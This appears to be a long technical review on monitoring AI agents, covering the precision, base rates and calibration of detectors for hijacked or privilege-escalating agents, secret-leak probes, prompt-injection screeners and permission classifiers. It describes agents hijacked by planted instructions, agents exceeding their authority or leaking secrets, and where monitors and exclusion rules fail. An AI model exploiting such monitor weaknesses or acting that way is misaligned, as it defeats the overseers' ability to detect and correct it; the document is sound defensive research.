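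Raghav (2026) measured how false alerts accumulate over a conversation in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. One agent holds a secret, such as an access token, and another agent asks for it for up to 20 rounds. Before each reply or tool call, a small classifier predicts whether the first agent is about to reveal the secret, using the agent's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Raghav set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 5% of calls in harmless conversations. Conversations in which the agent kept refusing had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of these conversations would contain at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, so assuming independence slightly overestimated the problem.

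The same tests agree with the formula for precision. On the open model Qwen3-32B, the classifier caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%), and 24% of the calls it flagged were leaks. About 2% of the scored calls were leaks, roughly a thousand times the fleet's base rate, which helps explain why precision was higher than the fleet's 1.8%.

Clustering varies from one detector to another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors that screen the output of an agent's tools for planted instructions. To get output that was certainly harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for the 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, which produced 339 outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them, and those flags fell in 59.8% of the tasks. In one task it classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with certainty. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of outputs, in 3.1% of tasks,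 which works out at three outputs in three different tasks, so its flags did not cluster.

Requiring a second detector to agree before raising an alert may help only a little, because detectors' errors tend to coincide. Under the odds formula, two detectors that each multiply the odds by 900 would together multiply them by 810,000 if their errors were independent, but the errors of detectors that read the same input may not be. Raghav paired his classifier with detectors that read the text of the conversation, and allowed each combination to stop at most one in twenty of the conversations in which the agent refused. The best pair caught 9 of the 38 leaking conversations, while the classifier alone caught 10.

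### Whether attacks are rare

Gates and Taylor reject the assumption that attacks are rare, at least on networks. They cite a study of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. Together they made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. By this count, most traffic was hostile, and only a small share of alarms would be false.

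The count depends on treating scans as attacks. A scan looks for ways in and usually finds none, and Gates and Taylor note that some organisations consider scanning a nuisance at best. If the security officer cares only about successful break-ins, the base rate is again tiny, and alerts about scans add to the work. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, makes a similar distinction among alerts from a real security operations centre. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but needs no response.

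The base rate for agents also depends on what counts as an escalation. Most alerts from a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be correct if every unnecessary use of a powerful tool counted, but most would be false if only harmful escalations did. The detector's developer could therefore raise its measured precision by adopting the broader definition, without helping analysts find any more harmful escalations.

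Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more log records, while intrusions would not increase at the same rate. This reasoning also applies to outside attacks on agents, since a company that doubles its number of agents does not necessarily attract twice as many attackers. It applies less to overeager agents. If each task carries a fixed chance that the agent will exceed its authority, doubling the number of tasks doubles both escalations and false alerts, so the base rate and precision stay the same.

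### Tests on detectors of hijacked agents

Researchers usually test agent detectors on data in which attacks are common. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems that look for compromised or abnormal agents. In the test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share. The selection was not a systematic review and may have missed some work.

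Tests often need a high share of attacks to measure recall, but the resulting precision doesn't carry over to real use, where attacks are rarer. Abbasi and colleagues account for this by measuring recall and the false-positive rate on a balanced test set, then calculating precision at a chosen attack rate with the formula derived above. The calculation assumes that attacks and legitimate sessions look the same in deployment as in the test, and that only their proportions change.

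The evaluation used two collections of traces. The first, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. The main test used 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary ones and 225 "hard negatives", which are legitimate sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The second collection contains recorded AgentDojo runs by five commercial models. Each detector scored each session once, after it had finished, and an alert would send that session to an analyst.

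Abbasi and colleagues built most of the detectors themselves. One was a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) that used ten behavioural features, such as the number of calls and the length of tool outputs. A second version also counted how often the agent called each tool. A small neural network used the sequence of calls, and a text classifier used the full trace, including any planted instructions. They set the threshold for each of these four to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data.

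Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall security software. For each step the agent takes, a language model reads the original request and the earlier steps, and judges whether the new step serves a goal that did not come from the user. They ran it with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial one. The table gives the AgentDrift results, with precision and alert numbers calculated for a 2% attack rate.

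| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Regression on behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Neural network on call sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
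| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

The regression on behaviour and tools has a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. In the test set, where half the sessions were hijacked, the same recall and false-positive rate give a precision of about 80%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision would fall to 0.4%.

The text classifier's perfect score is misleading. Abbasi and colleagues found that the program that generated AgentDrift used a different template for each type of session. The token "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions and under 5% of hijacked ones. The classifier had probably learned to recognise the templates. It did no better than chance on AgentDojo.

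AlignmentCheck was not trained on either collection. On the AgentDojo runs, the Llama version reached an AUROC of 0.930 and flagged 90.0% of compromised sessions and 17.3% of legitimate ones. At a 2% attack rate, that implies a precision of 0.096, so about nine in ten alerts would be false. This may be partly because AlignmentCheck flags a session if any single step looks suspicious, so each extra step in a legitimate session adds another chance of a false alert.

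The Claude version did better on AgentDojo, with a false-positive rate of 3.8% and a precision of 0.320. But the false-positive rate was measured on only 392 legitimate sessions, and the confidence interval for precision runs from 0.203 to 0.591. On AgentDrift its precision was 0.054, the joint lowest in the table. These precision figures also assume a 2% attack rate, which is high if harmful escalation is as rare as the few published figures suggest. If one session in 10,000 were hijacked, precision would be about 0.002 even with the better AgentDojo result.

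### The mix of legitimate cases

The false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of legitimate work, so it depends on the mix. The regression on behaviour and tools flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 0.117 if all the legitimate sessions are ordinary and 0.039 if all are hard negatives. The 0.076 in the table is for a mix with 27% hard negatives. Precision can therefore vary threefold with the share of hard negatives, even when the detector, threshold and attack rate stay the same.

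Failed attacks complicate the count further. The regression flagged 21.8% of sessions in which someone planted instructions but the agent didn't follow them. An analyst looking for hijacked agents might call these alerts false alarms, but they would be useful for finding and removing planted instructions. Abbasi and colleagues scored these sessions separately, so readers can decide whether to count the alerts as false.

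Liu's results show that even a large sample of legitimate text can give a misleading false-positive rate if it differs from the text the detector will screen. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails. It flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A company that relied on the web-page figure would expect about one false alert per 200 harmless tool outputs but could get more than 100.

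### Why AUROC does not reveal the problem

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random escalation a higher score than a random legitimate case. The comparison always involves one of each, so the regression's AUROC is 0.879 whether legitimate cases outnumber escalations by two to one or by 50,000 to one.

A detector can therefore have a very high AUROC and very low precision. Suppose the detector in the invented fleet ranks all million actions from most to least suspicious, with a thousand legitimate actions first, then the 20 escalations, then everything else. Each escalation outranks 99.9% of the legitimate actions, so the AUROC is 0.999. But the company has to accept a thousand false alerts to catch even one escalation. If it catches all 20, the precision is 2%.

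AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. When escalation is rare, the only useful part of the curve is the far left edge, where the false-positive rate is close to zero, and that edge contributes almost nothing to the area. Axelsson had to cut off one of his graphs at a false-positive rate of 0.01% to make this part visible.

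*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks for monitors that read a model's internal activations. With false alarms limited to 5%, the monitors detected 64.2% and 71.9% of the cases they were meant to catch. The benchmark with the higher AUROC had the lower detection rate. Results from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but these show that AUROC alone doesn't determine how well a detector performs at a usable threshold.

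A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the base rate, so a curve from a balanced test set greatly overstates how well a detector performs when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recalculate the curve for stated attack rates and report the area under it. For the regression on behaviour and tools, the area is 0.523 at a 10% attack rate, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. Random guessing would score about 0.02 at a 2% attack rate, so the regression is still much better than chance. Recalculating uses every attack in the test set, so it is more reliable than discarding attacks until they are rare. When Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks instead, the regression's confidence interval at 2% was about two and a half times as wide.

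The area under this curve still averages over many thresholds, most of which nobody would use. To decide whether to deploy a detector, a security team needs to know its precision, recall and number of alerts per day at one threshold, for a stated base rate and mix of legitimate work.

### When low precision is acceptable

A detector with low precision can still be useful. The fleet's detector flags about 1,018 of a million actions and catches 18 of the 20 escalations, so about one alert in 57 is real. If a script can settle each alert by looking up whether a manager approved the change, 57 checks take almost no effort. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each check, finding one real escalation takes more than nine hours. Even that could be worthwhile if the escalation would have destroyed a production database. In general, checking an alert is worthwhile when the precision multiplied by the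 loss prevented by catching a real escalation exceeds the cost of the check.

What happens after an alert therefore matters as much as precision. Raghav notes that if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the reviewer's workload depends on the share of calls flagged, but if any flag stops the agent, the disruption depends on the share of conversations with at least one flag. At his original threshold, stopping the agent would have interrupted 59% of the conversations in which it refused to leak anything. A threshold strict enough to interrupt only 5% of those conversations caught 26% of the conversations with leaks.

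Axelsson believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all, even if each took little effort to check and there were few enough to investigate. Later experiments give this some support. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 study in which people judged simulated alarms, 32% of which were real. Participants who had trained on alarms of which 52% were real caught more threats and made fewer false accusations than those who had trained on alarms of which 12% were real. Both training shares are far above the fleet's 1.8%.

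## Why do uncalibrated alerts swamp analysts, and what reduces the load?

The detector in the invented fleet raises about 1,018 alerts a day. If each one takes an analyst ten minutes to check, the company needs about 170 hours of analysts' time every day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Only three of those hours go on the 18 real escalations. Detectors usually attach a score to each alert, but the score is rarely an accurate estimate of how likely the alert is to be real. With such an estimate, analysts could start with the alerts most likely to be real and skip the least likely.

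### Ranking and calibration

A detector ranks well if it scores escalations above legitimate actions. It is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, define perfect calibration as P(*Y* = 1 | *h*(*X*) = *p*) = *p* for every score *p* the model can produce. Here *h*(*X*) is the model's score for case *X*, and *Y* = 1 means that the event happened. For example, 30% of the actions scored 0.3 should be escalations.

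A detector can rank actions well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Dividing every score by ten leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but ruins the calibration. A detector that scored every action in the fleet at the base rate of 0.00002 would be perfectly calibrated but would not rank the actions.

Without calibrated scores, a security team has to pick an alert threshold some other way. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, observe that people often rely on intuition or on looking at a plot. If the team alerts on the top 0.1% of each agent's daily scores, it gets five alerts for each agent, since each takes 5,000 actions a day. That makes 1,000 alerts a day across the 200 agents, even when none of them escalates. The rule also limits what the team can catch, because an agent that escalates 20 times in one day still gets only five alerts.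 Taking the cut-off from last month's scores would remove that limit, but an ordinary day would still bring about 1,000 alerts.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

A detector calibrated in testing gives the wrong probabilities once the base rate changes. Developers often train on data in which about half the cases are attacks, partly because some models detect a class poorly when trained on few examples of it. For example, 90% of the training cases with a score of 0.9 might be attacks, while only one case in a thousand overall is an attack in real use.

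A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds in the training data were 1 to 1, so the evidence behind the score multiplies the odds by 9. In real use the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 9 to 999, or 1 to 111. The score of 0.9 therefore means a probability of about 0.9%.

Phelps and colleagues give the same correction as a formula for undersampling, in which the developer keeps every attack but only a random share of the legitimate cases. If γ is the score and π₀ is the share of legitimate cases kept, then:

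corrected probability = γπ₀ / (1 − γ + γπ₀)

Balancing the data in the example means keeping one legitimate case in 999, so π₀ = 1/999 and the formula again gives about 0.009. At the fleet's base rate of 0.002%, the same score of 0.9 would mean about a 1 in 5,600 chance that the alert is real. For an alert to have an even chance of being real, its uncorrected score would have to be 0.999 at a base rate of one in a thousand, and 0.99998 in the fleet. A dashboard that rounds scores to two decimal places would show 1.00 both for these alerts and for alerts that are almost certainly real.

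The correction keeps the alerts in the same order, so the detector catches no more escalations than before. But it lets the team compare the probability of an attack with the effort of checking an alert. It assumes that attacks and legitimate actions look the same as they did in training, and that the model was calibrated on the training data. Phelps and colleagues warn that the formula does not correct the model's own errors.

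### Learning the correction from labelled cases

A team can instead learn the relation between scores and probabilities from cases that people have already investigated. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to them:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bs*))

Here *s* is the score, and the fitting procedure chooses *a* and *b* to match the known outcomes. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Suppose 2 of 100 cases with scores around 0.7 were real, but only 1 of 100 cases with scores around 0.8 was. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups into a single step at 1.5%.

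Platt scaling is a popular way to recalibrate models after undersampling, but Phelps and colleagues prove that it can't correctly calibrate a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly. The required correction is a straight line only if both the score and the probability are expressed as log odds, and Platt scaling uses the raw score. Converting the score to log odds first solves this. Standard Platt scaling can still work for a model that pushes its estimates towards 0.5 in a particular S-shaped pattern.

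Platt scaling and isotonic regression both need labelled escalations as well as labelled legitimate actions. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) gives the usual advice to use Platt scaling when data are scarce, because it has only two parameters to fit and isotonic regression can overfit a small sample. However, *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found that isotonic regression did better with very rare categories and only tens of labelled examples.

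The main difficulty with either method is that real escalations are rare. The lowest positive rate in Phelps and colleagues' simulated settings was about 0.22%, so a calibration set of 100,000 cases contained roughly 220 positives. The same number of randomly chosen actions from the fleet would contain about two. Labelling only the alerts finds escalations faster, but the detector's precision remains very uncertain. If analysts check 200 alerts and find three real escalations, the measured precision is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The team might therefore have to check anywhere from 23 to more than 300 alerts to find each real escalation. Labelling only the alerts also gives the team no information about the escalations that the detector missed.

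### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values avoid this shortage because they need only examples of normal behaviour. The team trains the detector on one set of normal actions and scores a separate reference set of *n* normal actions. It then compares each new action with the reference set:

p-value = (number of reference scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (*n* + 1)

If the reference set has 9,999 actions and four of them score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. If the system flags every action with a p-value of 0.001 or less, a legitimate action has at most a 0.1% chance of raising an alert. This limit holds however good the detector is, although a bad detector will catch few escalations.

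The guarantee limits the false-positive rate, but not the share of alerts that are false. In the fleet, a false-positive rate of 0.1% still means about 1,000 false alerts a day. To limit the share of false alerts, Hennhöfer and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a batch of p-values. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, where α is the share of false alerts that the team will accept. It then flags the *k* actions with the smallest p-values.

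For the fleet to get 36 alerts a day, half of them real, the 36th-smallest p-value would have to be at most 36 × 0.5 / 1,000,000, or 0.000018. No p-value can be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so the reference set would need about 56,000 normal actions, or eleven days of one agent's work. In a demonstration on a public data set, Hennhöfer and colleagues allowed up to 20% of alerts to be false and used 1,000 reference cases. The procedure found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alerts were false. With so few reference cases, however, it must flag either nothing or at least 0.5% of all cases, which is 250 times the fleet's base rate.

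The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning roughly that the order of the reference and new actions carries no information. An agent's actions often depend on earlier ones, and Hennhöfer and colleagues note that data collected over time tend to break this assumption, although newer methods relax it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, add that the basic guarantee is an average over possible reference sets, so a company with an unlucky set could get more false alerts than it expected. They propose a stricter version that holds for the company's particular set.

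### Setting the threshold by capacity

A company can also limit alerts to the number its staff can check. Three analysts who each spend six hours a day on alerts can check 108 at ten minutes each, so they could check only the 108 with the highest scores. This needs no labelled data and keeps the daily workload constant, but the number of escalations caught depends on the ranking. If the ranking were no better than random, checking 108 of the fleet's 1,018 alerts would find about two of the 18 real escalations.

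### Alerts in real security operations centres

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, already receive far more alerts than they can check by hand. In a 2024 study of true attacks and benign triggers, Yang and colleagues examined 115 million alerts from the network monitor at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's nine security staff received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Checking even 24,000 would take 4,000 hours at ten minutes each. From 2020, an automatic system handled some alerts by blocking the addresses involved. The table gives the causes of the alerts from December 2020 to July 2022.

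| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites the 0.01% figure as a share of daily alerts, but it does not describe a typical day. The 1,114 alerts behind the figure all came from three successful attacks, each lasting one day, and a single break-in through a misconfigured database caused 1,101 of them. Without that break-in, 13 of the 14.4 million alerts would have come from successful attacks, or about one in a million.

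Outside companies hired to test the centre's defences set off 2.7 million of the benign triggers, which are correct matches that need no response. Logging failures in the monitoring tool accounted for another 2.6 million. A more accurate detector would not remove alerts like these, because the rules are working as intended. Analysts need to know who is running a test, but that information was often missing. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up.

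Despite the many alerts, the network monitor raised no relevant alert for four of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. In all four, the attacker had taken over an existing account. The account owners noticed two of these attacks, and other people or tools found the other two. An agent using a colleague's token would look much like these attackers to a network monitor. The figures come from one unusually open research network, and Yang and colleagues do not expect them to hold for every organisation.

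Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people who worked in seven security operations centres. The number in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false positives, which the analyst said the team must still check. Later papers have treated it as a more general finding. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the estimate mostly reflects benign triggers and does not measure how well the tools perform. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. Ten of the 20 also gave numbers, which differed widely. One said that 1 in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate.

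The interviews also show why analysts can't just switch off a noisy rule. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name contained "drop table", which is also a command for deleting a database table. Every sale set off the alert for database attacks, but the customer still needed the rule. Some analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks also pass on doubtful alerts because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine.

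### Approving the same prompt again and again

Many coding agents ask their users for permission before they run a command, so users have to review alerts as an analyst would. Anthropic tested how well 1,053 paid professional testers did this. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's permission classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so 110 got past both.

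The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed about the same. This fits the idea that people stop reading prompts when nearly all of them are harmless, though Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous prompt.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product in a test environment. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database was at risk. They didn't know what the study was measuring, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks safe ones.

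In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may look harder at plans because plans come up less often and cover more of the work, or they may have more opinions about plans than about individual commands.

### Ordering alerts by risk

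Most remedies deal with alerts after a detector has produced them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats a criticism that such tools are "end of pipe" solutions and that more specific rules would prevent much of the work. For agents, a specific rule might alert only when an agent assigns a different role from the one in an approved request. There is also little evidence from the field. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening, and only a small subset had tested a system in a working security operations centre.

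Risk-based alerting raises an alert's priority according to what else has happened on the same machine or account. A new user account or a burst of outgoing traffic may mean little alone, but both on one machine within an hour are worth investigating. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five signals on eight sets of alerts from four simulated networks and one real company, where they staged an attack. They assumed that analysts would work down the ranked list until they ran out of time. The table gives the mean AUROC for each signal, with the best time window for signals that use one.

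| Signal | An alert scores higher if | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | its rule has a higher severity level | 0.72 |
| Accumulation | many alerts occur close together | 0.81 |
| Variety | different kinds of alert occur close together | 0.87 |
| Rarity | its type is uncommon | 0.48 |
| Irregularity | its type does not recur on a schedule | 0.57 |
| Weighted combination | the other signals together indicate risk | 0.92 |

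Uetz and colleagues chose the combination's weights for each set of alerts using the other seven sets, so the 0.92 is not just the result of tuning to the test data. Rarity did slightly worse than chance, probably because some attacks set off so many alerts of the same type that the type became common. A team that treats every rare event as suspicious could therefore rank such an attack near the bottom.

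The method works much better after the event than during it. By default, it uses alerts from both before and after the one it is scoring. When Uetz and colleagues restricted it to earlier alerts, the combination's mean AUROC fell to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone. An analyst reviewing yesterday's sessions has the later alerts, but an analyst trying to stop an agent before it deletes a database does not.

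The test also does not show how the method performs when attacks are very rare. Attacks caused between 1% and 98% of the alerts in the eight sets. Uetz and colleagues left out another set, in which only two of 130,000 alerts came from an attack, because the results would have been too unstable. The combination scored AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00 on the two sets with the smallest shares of attack alerts (1% and 3%). But with 130,000 alerts, even an AUROC of 0.99 would rank about 1,300 false alerts above each real one on average. Companies that have adopted risk-based alerting report large gains, such as a rise in the share of real alerts from 7% to 33%, but Uetz and colleagues treat these reports as anecdotal.

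### Grouping alerts

Grouping combines related alerts into one case, so an analyst can investigate them together. In the database break-in at the supercomputing centre, 1,069 of the 1,101 alerts came from one compromised server trying to log in to other machines. One case could have covered those 1,069 alerts. For agents, the session is a natural group because its actions share a user and a task. Grouping saves more work when false alerts cluster. The fleet's 1,000 false alerts could form anywhere from five cases to 1,000.

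Grouping can also lose evidence. If an attacker scanned 200 machines, the monitoring tool at the supercomputing centre would record a single alert without listing the machines, so Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of alerts. They recovered many of the missing addresses from connection logs, but the centre deletes those logs after two years. A grouped alert about an agent should therefore keep the individual tool calls, with their times and the resources they accessed.

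### Automated triage

Triage means deciding whether to close an alert or pass it on for a fuller investigation. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents could do this. Each agent received one alert and could search the surrounding logs. They tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning on 1,247 alerts from a simulated four-day attack, of which 225 were related to the attack. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

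The agents often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. When their searches for surrounding activity returned nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, even though the agent might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own answer made the results worse. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

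Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that splits the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, a third challenges the proposal and a fourth judges the result. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed on 18.4% of all alerts. These figures imply that it passed on about 1.2% of the harmless ones. If it did equally well on the fleet's 1,018 alerts, it would pass on about 29 a day, 17 of them real, and reduce the analysts' work from 170 hours to about five.

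That would be a remarkable saving, but the test was probably much easier than the fleet would be. Two rules about failed requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Forwarding every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts and forwarded no harmless ones, which is better than the new system did. Only two of the attack alerts concerned privilege escalation, so the results are weak evidence about cases in which an escalation and a legitimate action produce the same log entry.

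### Suppression rules

The quickest way to deal with a noisy rule is to add an exception. For example, one public rule alerts when someone deletes important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades to Microsoft's antivirus software kept setting it off, so in 2022 a maintainer excluded every account whose name ends in a dollar sign, which normally indicates a machine rather than a person.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced such exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the collection's only one for an attack technique. Their explanation is that someone has a reason to add an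 exclusion when the noise appears, but nobody is responsible for removing it. Anyone who wanted to remove it would also have to find out why it was added and whether anything now depends on it.

An old exclusion may still be justified, since the harmless program that prompted it may still be running. The danger depends on who can meet the exclusion's conditions. Of the exclusions based on a file's path, 64.1% would apply to any program with a suitable filename, and an attacker could choose such a name without special rights. Another 33.0% required the program to be in a protected location. The study covers a shared public collection, so a company's own exclusions may have a different history.

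Exempting agents from detection rules carries an additional risk. A company might exempt its coding agent from the rule against decrypting browser data so that the agent can test websites. If a malicious page later hijacked the agent, the exemption would cover the hijacked session too. Limiting the exemption to one task and one test account, with an expiry date, would leave much less activity exempt.

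Users of coding agents create similar exceptions for themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some commands run without a permission prompt. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command. Another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. When the permission classifier is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest of these rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

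## How is a behavioural baseline built for one agent?

A behavioural baseline describes how one agent normally acts, so a detector can compare each new action with it. Baselines are most useful when every access check passes, for instance when an agent logs in with a valid token that belongs to another team. Building a baseline requires deciding which identity to follow, what to log, how much history to use and how to score departures from normal behaviour.

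### From user profiles to system calls

Behavioural baselines are much older than language models. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed keeping a statistical profile of each user's logins, commands and file accesses, and reporting activity that departed from it. Denning assumed that someone who abuses a system uses it abnormally. Her profiles could describe one user or a group, and she included templates for profiling new users.

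Stephanie Forrest and colleagues applied the idea to programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). A running program uses system calls to request services from the operating system, such as opening a file. Forrest and colleagues recorded the short sequences of system calls that the mail program sendmail made in normal use. Attacks on sendmail produced sequences missing from the record.

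An agent is harder to profile than sendmail. Its tools are usually fixed, but a language model chooses which to call next, so the program's code doesn't determine the order of the calls.

### One identity per agent

Suppose a company's backup agent and its mail agent share an account. The backup agent reads every file, and the mail agent sends messages to outside addresses. A baseline for the account would include both activities. If a malicious email made the mail agent read every file and send the contents out, each action would look normal. With separate accounts, the mail agent's first bulk read would stand out.

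The security company Darktrace reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends distinct identities for agents, so that their activity isn't hidden in the accounts of people or services. Aembit, which sells access management for software, notes that some agents use their own credentials and others act with permissions delegated by a user. In the second case, a separate account isn't enough, because the outside service may record only the user's name. The company running the agent then has to record the agent's identity itself, for example at a gateway that carries all the agent's tool calls.

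The log must also record which user started each session, because one agent may do different work for different people. Changing database permissions is routine when a database administrator started the session, but it is worth checking when a marketing trainee did.

### Events and features

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that some logging methods follow a whole run, some record individual calls to models and tools, and others record messages between agents. A baseline for privilege needs the individual tool calls and their arguments. Logging permission information, such as the scopes the agent held at the time of each call, also helps.

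Developers can collect these events inside the agent's software or intercept them at a boundary such as a gateway. Interception requires no access to the agent's internals, but it can miss plans and reasoning that never cross the boundary.

The next step is to turn the events into features, which are the properties that the baseline will count or compare.

| Feature | What the baseline records | An escalation that might stand out |
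|---|---|---|
| Tool | Share of calls to each tool | First use of a tool that creates accounts |
| Resource | Files, databases and mailboxes the agent reaches | Reading a configuration file that holds tokens |
| Argument type | Class of argument, such as a read-only or administrator role | Assigning an administrator role instead of a billing-reader role |
| Order | Which call follows which | Assigning a role without first looking up an approval |
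| Rate | Calls per minute or per session | Copying thousands of customer records |
| Role changes | Roles the agent assumes or grants | Assuming a role it has never held |

The exact arguments in an agent's tool calls are a noisy feature for a baseline. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 office-style tasks, with identical instructions each time. The overlap between the arguments in two runs of the same task averaged 0.69, where 1 means identical. The models varied their search terms, date formats and wording, and this variation had no measurable effect on whether they completed the task.

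But one argument alone can make a call an escalation, as the role name did in the billing incident. Sorting arguments into types keeps such differences and discards most of the harmless variation.

Some features summarise a whole session. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes action entropy, which measures how widely an agent spreads its calls over different types of action:

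*H* = −Σ *p_i* log₂ *p_i*

Here *p_i* is the share of calls of type *i*. An agent that uses only one tool has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its calls equally among four tools has an entropy of 2 bits. A search for credentials in many places might raise the entropy, but so might a legitimate task that requires exploration.

Features that help detect suspicious behaviour in people don't always work for software. A person's login from an unfamiliar place at an odd hour is suspicious, but Aembit points out that a cloud function calling a service from a new region at the same hour may be scaling up automatically.

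### How much history to use

The training window is the period of past activity that supplies the baseline. If it is too short, it will miss rare but legitimate work, and the detector will flag that work later. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, derive how many sessions are enough to observe every normal transition at least once, where a transition is one type of action following another:

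*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ)

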